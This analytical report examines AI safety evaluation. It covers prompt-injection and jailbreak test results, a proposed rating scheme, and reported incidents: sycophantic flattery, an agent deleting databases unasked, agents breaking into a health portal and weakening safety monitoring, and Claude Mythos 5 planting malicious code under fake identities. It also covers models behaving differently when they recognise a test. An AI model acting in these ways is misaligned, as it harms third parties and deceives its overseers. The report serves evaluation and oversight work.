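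Two other firms found little. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 questions, both on subjects that also have legitimate uses.

Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It defines this as a jailbreak that is easy to find and use, works on many tasks and adds a lot to the attacker's abilities. The claim is narrow, since Anthropic also makes it about Fable 5, the model to which the US government cut off access over an alleged hacking jailbreak.

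In OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who read only one of these results would think the older model either nearly unbreakable or quite weak, depending on which one they read.

The two results probably measure different things. OpenAI presents its figures as evidence of progress in the model's own refusals, which are one layer of defence, while FAR.AI attacked the service with the other layers in place. OpenAI's jailbreaks may also be stronger, since it collected them through its own intensive search. And 41% of requests is well below the 75% that FAR.AI requires to call a jailbreak universal.

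### One prompt-injection table, line by line

The most informative table in Anthropic's card covers coding agents. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 scenarios in which a planted instruction is meant to redirect the agent. Shade then made 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan ran the test with and without *probes*, which inspect what an agent's tools return and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

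| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.61% | 29 of 40 | 0.42% | 12 of 40 |
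| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% | 4 of 40 | 0.20% | 7 of 40 |

In the first line, Shade made 8,000 attempts on Fable 5.1 and succeeded about 741 times. With probes it succeeded about 164 times, nearly four-fifths fewer. But the number of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once fell only from 31 to 18. If an attacker can try 200 times and needs only one success, the probes protect much less than the drop in successful attempts suggests.

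If every attempt had a 2.05% chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts predicts that 200 attempts would break 39 of the 40 scenarios. Shade broke only 18, so its successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, as in Arena's results for repeated requests. Within those 18 scenarios, about 4.6% of attempts worked, which gives an attacker an even chance of success within 15 tries. In each of the other 22, all 200 attempts failed.

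Fable 5, in the second line, is hardly different from its successor. A gap of two scenarios could easily be chance.

Without probes, fewer than a third as many of Shade's attempts succeeded against Opus 5 as against Fable 5.1, but Shade still broke 27 scenarios with Opus 5, compared with 31 with Fable 5.1. Adding probes helped Opus 5 more than Fable 5.1, reducing the number of broken scenarios to 11. Opus 5 was slightly more vulnerable with thinking turned off.

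Sonnet 5 is a less capable model than the others and by far the hardest to redirect. In the last line, Shade unexpectedly succeeded more often with the probes on. The difference is between about 12 and 16 successes out of 8,000, so it is more likely due to luck than to the probes.

Anthropic calls its assumptions about the attacker deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually can't practise on the exact scenario, and 200 attempts might attract attention. But Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and did not retrain it for the new ones, so someone who trained an attacker directly on Fable 5.1 might do better than 9.26%.

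Anthropic's other main injection test uses 1,804 known attacks from Gray Swan's public contests, spread over 37 scenarios. The attack success rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. These figures rest on only five successes in 7,124 runs (about 0.07%), so the true rate per run could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%. Four of the five successes occurred on Fable 5.1 itself, which contradicts paddo's claim that every successful break in the card's attack tests ran on the older model that takes over when a filter triggers.

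The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against the known contest attacks but much worse against Shade. Within 15 attempts, the contest attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. The reversal may be partly because the contest attacks also cover tool use and agents that operate a computer's screen, while Shade's test covers only coding. But that difference can't explain why Shade succeeded so often against Fable 5.1. On coding alone, the contest attacks had a 0.3% chance of breaking the model in 15 tries, while Shade succeeded on 9.26% of single tries. Anthropic's summary at the front of the card says the model is its most robust yet on the contest attacks but does not mention the Shade result.

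Agents that operate a screen did worse than the overall 1.0%, with a rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts, while the rate for tool use was zero. Screen agents have been a problem for some time. According to figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that the security company SuperAlign attributes to Anthropic, attacks on a screen agent succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. The 78.6% and 57.1% are rough, since they would fit a test with only 14 scenarios, in which attacks succeeded in 11 without safeguards and 8 with them.

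None of these rates covers flaws in the product around the model. VentureBeat describes an attack by PromptArmor on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with the files in a user's folder. PromptArmor put a document with hidden instructions into the folder, and Claude sent private data out through Anthropic's web address, which the sandbox allowed. A better model might have ignored the instructions, but a stricter sandbox would have blocked the transfer regardless of what the model did.

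### Which figures can be compared

Gray Swan's contest attacks are the best basis for comparing companies, because one tester sent the same attacks to every model. After 15 attempts, the strongest model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These differences are too large to be the result of small flaws in the method.

The comparison still has flaws. Gray Swan tested Claude without its injection probes, but other companies' public services may have had similar protection. Qwen 3.8 was not tested on the screen-operating scenarios, which were the hardest for Fable 5.1, so Qwen's average may look too good. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, which tend to do worse because the attacks were made for them. The comparison was also soon out of date. By December, two Gemini 4 models were ahead of Claude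 on prompt injection in Gray Swan's tracker.

OpenAI's 91.5% and Anthropic's 94.67% can't be compared, although both measure the share of harmful requests that a model refused. OpenAI used jailbreaks about hacking, while Anthropic used plain requests on 16 subjects in seven languages. Each company also wrote its own prompts and grading rules.

Even figures for the same model can change from one card to the next. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Gray Swan's attacks had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. By then the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, so the rate probably rose because the test was harder. Comparing the July figure for Opus 5 with the September figure for Fable 5.1 would suggest that attacks succeed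 half as often against Fable 5.1, but the September figures for both models show that they succeed about a fifth as often.

The Decoder based its headline on another result, a 0% success rate for attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. In the September card, Anthropic says it developed its browser attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then tried them on newer models. If the July test worked the same way, Opus 5 resisted attacks made for its predecessor, which is encouraging but far from a solution.

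Developers also revise their cards. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to the alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. A buyer who copies a figure from a card should therefore also note the date.

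### Results before and after mitigation

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), FAR.AI asks developers to divide their results differently, by reporting what a model can do before they add safeguards and what users can get from it afterwards. The first result shows how much harm could result if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model. The second shows whether the safeguards work, and FAR.AI wants it to include tests of the safeguards under attack.

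FAR.AI gave four models a set of chemistry questions that were mild enough not to trigger refusals. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

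GPT-4o and o1 would score similarly on a test of knowledge alone, as would o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a test of refusals alone, even though a thief would gain much more from a stolen copy of o1 than of Gemini. The argument doesn't depend on the numbers, which come from four models that are long out of date. FAR.AI also had no access to versions without safeguards, so its first column is only a substitute for a real test before mitigation.

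FAR.AI found at the time that OpenAI reported both kinds of result for o1, Anthropic reported only the first kind, and Google reported only the second for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic has since reported more. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack in 245 of 250 trials on a test version of Firefox without some of the browser's usual defences. With Fable 5.1's filters on, every hacking test triggered them and the work went to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 offers no more help with hacking than that older model.

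But nobody in those tests was trying to get past the filters, so the conclusion applies to people who ask plainly. The evidence about people who try to get past the filters comes from Trajectory Labs and the other red-teamers. There are therefore two "after mitigation" results, one for ordinary use and one for adversarial pressure. A developer that published only the first could truthfully say it had reported results before and after mitigation, while leaving out the adversarial result, which matters most to FAR.AI.

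One objection is that criminals could use results from before mitigation to choose which model to break or steal. FAR.AI's minimum demand partly addresses this, since a developer would only have to disclose whether the model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance. Access is a harder problem. FAR.AI wants government institutes to test models without safeguards, but Anthropic is tightening its security and now requires outside evaluations to run with its blocking filters on. Anthropic has good reason for this, since attackers would want to steal an unfiltered version from a tester. But outsiders who work under this rule must take the developer's word for how the model behaves without the filters.

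### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act treats accidental failures and attacks separately. Its fourth paragraph requires a high-risk AI system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The fifth requires it to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses, for instance with poisoned training data or adversarial examples. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. Neither article specifies the type of attacker or the number of attempts to test, so one provider could comply by reporting a figure for a single attempt while another reports one for 200.

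The fourth paragraph also covers only part of ordinary use. It applies to a system that breaks down when it receives a garbled form, but not to one that refuses harmless questions or answers a hazardous question from a naive user.

These duties apply to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, and not to a general chatbot as such. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of them were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. A provider should check the amended Act before relying on any of these dates.

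Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial tests. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply, and Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to satisfy the code. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code sends the EU's AI Office a model report, which describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Under the code, safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks, and testers should be as skilled as realistic attackers.

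The code covers large-scale dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and loss of control over AI. It does not require a figure for over-refusal, and a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose to one patient would largely fall outside it. The public may not see the results, because signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), one such summary, contains no attack success rates.

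## Incidents of 2025 and 2026: serious failures with no attacker

In several incidents since 2025, AI models did serious damage, or tried to, although nobody was trying to get past their safeguards. These incidents contradict the common assumption that ordinary use produces nothing worse than annoyances, such as a refusal to explain what an anagram is. A developer who believed this would spend most of its safety effort on malicious users.

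### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version agreed with users far too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly frank account of how OpenAI came to release the update.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their replies and adjusting the models to produce more replies like the highly rated ones. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the ratings. People tend to like replies that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the votes, together with other changes, weakened the part of the ratings that had limited flattery.

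Scores on the standard behaviour tests generally looked good before launch, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI overruled them because of the good results from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

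The trial with users was a poor way to catch the model's flattery. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up votes, so flattery would have improved the results, just as it had improved the ratings in training.

For most people, the harm was probably slight, such as hearing that a mediocre business idea was brilliant. But OpenAI also says that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder. This was still ordinary use, because someone who was really ill might have asked in the same plain words.

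OpenAI concluded that it should treat faults of personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when it cannot measure them exactly. It also added tests for sycophancy. These should catch sycophancy if it recurs, but they would not have helped with the 2026 failures, which involved agents.

### Agents that went beyond their tasks

An agent can do damage directly, without a user acting on its bad advice. In July 2026, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded complaints from several developers that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files and whole databases without permission. A filter for malicious requests would not have helped, because the developers hadn't made any.

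Other incidents involved OpenAI's own use of its agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts that outside researchers found on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In July, OpenAI's agents also launched cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

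In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says that before the attack on Hugging Face it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and had reported them, partly in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6. It did not report the wiki episode until the press did, because it considered the episode similar to cases it had already shared. OpenAI concluded that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised a framework.

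By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 such cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune. In November, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had also found agents weakening its safety monitoring during routine work.

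A buyer who checked only published incidents in July would have missed both the wiki and Medicare incidents. Ratings that rely on developers' disclosures therefore omit incidents that developers have not yet disclosed.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

The best-documented case comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which seven models had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Customers don't normally get models in this configuration.

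Agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, across ten runs. Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted sibling of Fable 5, took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious run, the testers' instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then found that a machine in the test contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and decided to plant malicious code in a project there, expecting the machine to download it. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test.

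Mythos 5 opened an account through an anonymity network, submitted the code and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human. An outside developer ran some of the code in a sandbox and warned the maintainers. Mythos 5 then created a second false identity to vouch for the change. The maintainers never accepted the change, and the run ended when the model used up its token budget. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

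The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs agents behaved this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

Earlier tests had given little sign of this. Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos 5 that the model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, and that its general behaviour was roughly comparable to that of the older Opus 4.8. The model failed badly with no attacker involved, even though it was unusually hard for outsiders to redirect.

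Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) stresses that internet access was on and that the safeguards Anthropic deploys with Fable 5 were off. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said that Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged it immediately. That is somewhat reassuring for Fable 5's customers, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Mythos 5 itself ships without those safeguards.

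Anthropic also replayed the run many times from different points, with no real internet access. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might suffer, the figure fell to 13%. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suspects that a kind of "momentum" keeps the model going. If that is right, a test that checks only whether an agent accepts a bad task will miss much of the danger, since the agent may drift into harmful behavior later.

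The institute's replays fit this explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before it submitted the code. They edited the summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays. Mythos 5 would have scored much better on a questionnaire about right and wrong than its conduct deserved.

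### Pressure and severity are two axes

The incidents fall into four cells, according to whether anyone was attacking and whether the failure was serious. The table grades each failure by the harm it could plausibly have caused. Grading by actual harm would make Mythos 5's attack look trivial just because a maintainer was paying attention.

| | Minor failure | Serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary use** | GPT-4o praises a mediocre idea; OpenAI's agents fill a dormant wiki with posts | GPT-4o celebrates a user's hunger; GPT-5.6 Sol deletes databases; OpenAI's agents break into the Medicare portal and weaken monitoring; Mythos 5 tries to plant malicious code |
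| **Adversarial pressure** | A hacker gets GPT-4o to reveal its hidden instructions | Testers find a universal jailbreak for hacking on GPT-5.5 |

The minor failure under attack involved the same GPT-4o update. Fortune (2025) reported that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known hacker, claimed to have tricked the model into revealing the standing instructions OpenAI gives it. He compared them with the instructions in place after OpenAI withdrew the update to see what had changed. A developer might prefer to keep these instructions private, but nobody was hurt. A test that counted successful attacks would record this as a failure but miss the deleted databases.

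Some of the placements are debatable. The wiki posts themselves were only a nuisance, but agents that post 17,000 times where nobody asked them to could do worse elsewhere. UK AISI says its incident did not occur in "ordinary use", meaning use by the public. The incident belongs in the top row here because nobody was trying to make the model attack outsiders, but it is poor evidence of how often a customer would see such behaviour.

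Structural engineers sort limit states by consequence, so they would read this table by column. Severity scales for jailbreaks cover only the bottom row. A buyer needs to know both how severe a failure is and whether an attacker caused it.

### Rare failures need very many trials

Testers estimate the failure rate in ordinary use by sampling, so they can miss serious failures if these are very rare. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 100,000. Testers using 12,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's test, would have an 89% chance of finding no such answer. By the rule of three, they would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 100,000.

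OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. Even at that rate, 5,000 people would get a dangerous answer every week if each user had one conversation a week.

For agents, it isn't even clear what total to divide the number of incidents by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches of the company's records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

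| Records | Serious cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in UK AISI's test | 9 of 43 runs | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 in 141,000 transcripts | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 in 481 million transcripts | About 1 in 120 million |

The three rates cover different models and slightly different kinds of misconduct, but they probably differ mostly because the agents had different opportunities to misbehave. An agent can't attack a stranger's server without an internet connection, and in most of the 481 million transcripts it may have had neither a connection nor a reason to attack. A developer could therefore truthfully quote a rate of "one in 120 million" for behaviour that is common in the situations where it is possible.

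Testers can save trials by creating those situations on purpose. The rate in use is then

rate in use = share of tasks that resemble the test × failure rate in the test.

If an agent misbehaves in 60% of such tests and one real task in 100,000 resembles them, it would misbehave in six tasks per million. The share of real tasks that resemble the tests is usually harder to estimate than the misbehavior rate, because only the developer and its customers can see the real tasks.

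### Models that recognise the test

Sampling is also reliable only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that realizes it is being tested may behave differently. It may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model behaves better than usual because it thinks someone is checking its conduct.

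Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges similar to the one in July and found both kinds of recognition. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why a model held back and whether it described its tool results as fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back | Said tool results were fabricated |
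|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
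| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model usually wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave better with a real connection. But the attacks still broke the rules of its task, and believing that a target is simulated is a weak excuse when that belief may be wrong. In July, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real maintainer as part of the exercise. One of its arguments was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also keep such files.

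The two zero scores also had different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task.

Even so, newer Claude models may have done well partly because they recognised the test. They suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI can't rule out that recognising the test made the models cautious.

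A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Let a be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test and r its failure rate when it does not. If it never fails when it recognises the test, then

measured rate = (1 − a) × r.

If a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails when it does, a measured failure rate of 1% means it fails 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. If recognition makes no difference to its behaviour, its true failure rate is 1%.

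Testers can't measure *a* very well. Mythos 5 raised the idea that it was in a test of alignment in 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The 45% could be too high because the question may have prompted the thought, and the 2% could be too low if the model doesn't write down everything that affects its behaviour. An ordinary-use score should at least be reported with both figures.

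More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up from April. None of the models tested could reliably distinguish its transcripts from those of real use. Newer models may be better at telling them apart, so testers would have to repeat that check for each new model.

Incidents from real use largely avoid the problem, but they don't show how often failures occur. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an independent evaluator, leaves out tests designed to provoke misconduct. Of its 24 incidents from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This imbalance probably has more to do with how much each company publishes than with how its agents behave. A rating based only on the number of incidents would penalise the company that reported the most.

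## A rating in two parts: worked example and objections

The two-part rating below is an illustration that no organisation has adopted, and many of its numbers are invented. It rates Model G, an imaginary general-purpose assistant that anyone can use through a website. The first part gives the expected number of harmful failures per million ordinary uses, sorted by severity, and the rate of over-refusal. The second part lists four attackers of increasing strength and records whether the system withstood each one.

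### Ordinary use: failures per million

A failure rate on a benchmark does not show how often users will meet the failure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying it by how common such requests are in real use, much as testers can do for rare misconduct by agents:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × in-the-wild prevalence.

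Yu and colleagues illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They take its refusal rates from the safety benchmark AIR 2024 and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The table restates their figures per million requests and adds a column of recalculated results.

| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Not refused per million, as published | Not refused per million, recalculated |
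|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | About 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | About 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | About 11,500 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | About 1,200 | 9,014 |

The last two published results do not follow from the formula. They would if the two prevalences were swapped, so two entries are most likely in the wrong rows, although the table alone doesn't show whether these are the prevalences or the results. The mistake changes which category looks worst, but the main point still holds. The model's failure rates differ about ninefold between categories, while the calibrated frequencies differ at least 800-fold.

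The formula counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, and it relies on real requests resembling the benchmark's prompts. But a WildChat request in the violence category might be for a battle scene in a novel, which a model should write. The formula also leaves out severity, though 11 bad answers about self-harm may well be worse than 9,014 about sex.

Most benchmarks ignore severity too. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Most of the benchmarks, 170 in all, test for dangers that were already understood, using triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of known dangers, and just two look for failures that nobody had foreseen. A rating built entirely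 from existing benchmarks would probably have included no test for agents that post 17,000 times on a stranger's wiki.

For Model G, the testers sort failures into four levels and apply the formula to each. The limits in the last column are invented. Engineers who design emergency shut-off systems set comparable targets, called safety integrity levels, for how often a system may fail dangerously.

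| Severity | Example of a failure | Relevant requests per million | Failure rate | Failures per million | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Praises a hopeless business plan | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Moderate | Writes a threatening letter to a neighbour | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 100 |
| Serious | Recommends a dangerous dose | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 1 |
| Extreme | Gives usable help with a weapon | 10 | 0.05% | 0.005 | 0.01 |

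Model G also refuses 0.4% of harmless requests. Nearly all requests are harmless, so that comes to about 4,000 unnecessary refusals per million uses.

The model exceeds the limit for serious failures. Its developer could add a filter that catches 80% of the dangerous doses, which would reduce the three failures to 0.6. If the filter also blocked one in ten legitimate questions about doses, it would cause about 300 extra refusals per million uses. Many developers would accept that, but a buyer should see both the failure rate and the number of extra refusals.

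Testing each kind of request separately also saves work. By the rule of three, testers need 3,000 questions about doses without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. They would have to read about a million ordinary conversations to find that many.

The buyer can also replace the prevalences with their own figures. In a pharmacy, one question in five might be about a dose. At the same 0.1% failure rate, that would mean 200 serious failures per million uses instead of three, so Model G would be a poor choice there. The rating should therefore include the failure rates as well as the totals.

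The testers leave the four levels separate because a total would depend on the weights they chose. If one serious failure counted as much as 1,000 minor ones, the three dangerous doses would outweigh all the flattery, but if it counted as much as 100, they would not.

Over-refusals also need to be sorted by type of request, because developers block some legitimate requests on purpose. Anthropic divides hacking-related requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups. Its filters are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a client's network to test its defences. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as a safety margin. They are not meant to block benign work, such as analysing logs or installing security updates. A security company would want to know the refusal rates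 for the last two groups separately, because only refusals of benign work are always mistakes, while refusals of low-risk dual uses are partly policy.

### A ladder of four attackers

The second part of the rating lists the attacker's resources, much as the label on a safe lists the burglar's tools and the time he has. Testers play each attacker in turn, with the same safeguards on as in the ordinary-use tests. The system passes if they cannot find a universal jailbreak with that attacker's resources. They repeat the tests for each hazard. Model G's results for hacking are below.

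| Attacker | Access | Time | Money for model fees | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Free account | One evening | None | Copies published jailbreaks | Pass |
| Persistent | Paid account and a script | One week | $100 | Combines known techniques at random | Pass |
| Skilled | Paid account and a script | One week | $100 | Picks techniques from experience and adapts them to the replies | Fail |
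| Well funded | Many accounts | Six months | $1 million | Employs a team of experts with their own automated search | Fail |

The persistent and skilled attackers have the same access, time and money, so any difference between their results shows how much skill adds. The testers did not need to play the well-funded attacker, because that attacker could hire the skilled one.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a real model, would fail at the lowest rung because of the public jailbreak described in *Security Stress Test*. For an agent that reads email or web pages, the ladder would also need a rung for an attacker who has no account and can only plant text for the agent to find.

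### Adding partial factors

Hiring experts takes time and money, so testers may have only the results of an automated search. They could allow for stronger attackers by adding a margin, as structural engineers do when they multiply the load and divide the strength. The check would be

attacker's budget × skill factor ≤ measured cost of a jailbreak ÷ cost factor.

The left side corresponds to the design load and the right side to the design resistance. Suppose the attacker has $100, the skill factor is 25 and the cost factor is 3. The design load is then $2,500. The table applies this check to the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, using the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

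| Model | Measured cost | Check without factors ($100) | Cost divided by 3 | Check with factors ($2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | Fail | $19 | Fail |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | Pass | $93 | Fail |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200 | Pass | More than $4,700 | Pass |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,200 | Pass | More than $4,700 | Pass |

The factors change only Gemini's result. Gemini passes without them because $278 is more than the attacker's $100, but it fails by a wide margin with them. FAR.AI's other results suggest that failing is the right verdict for a skilled attacker. FAR.AI's expert broke Gemini with 46.2% of the combinations tried. At roughly $5 per combination, each jailbreak would cost about $11, so $100 would buy about nine.

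The skill factor of 25 comes from comparing that expert with the random search. The expert's success rate per combination tried was about 12 times that of random search on Grok and 26 times on Gemini, and 25 is close to the larger ratio. The Gemini ratio is uncertain because random search found only 18 jailbreaks in 1,000 tries. Given the role of chance in that count, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 40.

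A single skill factor also can't suit every model. Random search succeeded on Grok 6.3% of the time, so even an expert who always succeeded would do only about 16 times better. Skill can make a much bigger difference on a strong model, where random attacks almost never work. The factor of 25 is therefore too high for Grok and may be far too low for Claude Fable 5. It also reflects only an expert's choice of fixed techniques, and an attacker who adapts to the model's replies could do better.

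The cost factor of 3 is arbitrary, but it roughly covers one source of variation reported in *AI Security Leaderboard*. When FAR.AI varied the number of requests in the attacker's first quick screen from one to 30, its typical cost estimate ranged from $285 to $979 for Gemini and from $122 to $323 for Grok. But FAR.AI also found that the cost rises almost in proportion to the number of requests the attacker uses to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. A factor of 3 does not cover an attacker who is satisfied with 21 of these requests instead of 103 and so pays about a fifth as much.

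The factors affect these four verdicts only through their product, 75, and any product between 3 and 142 would give the same verdicts. The check without factors is less robust. FAR.AI's estimates for an attacker who screens first put Grok at $102 to $206 in the four domains where FAR.AI found a jailbreak, and on those figures Grok would pass too.

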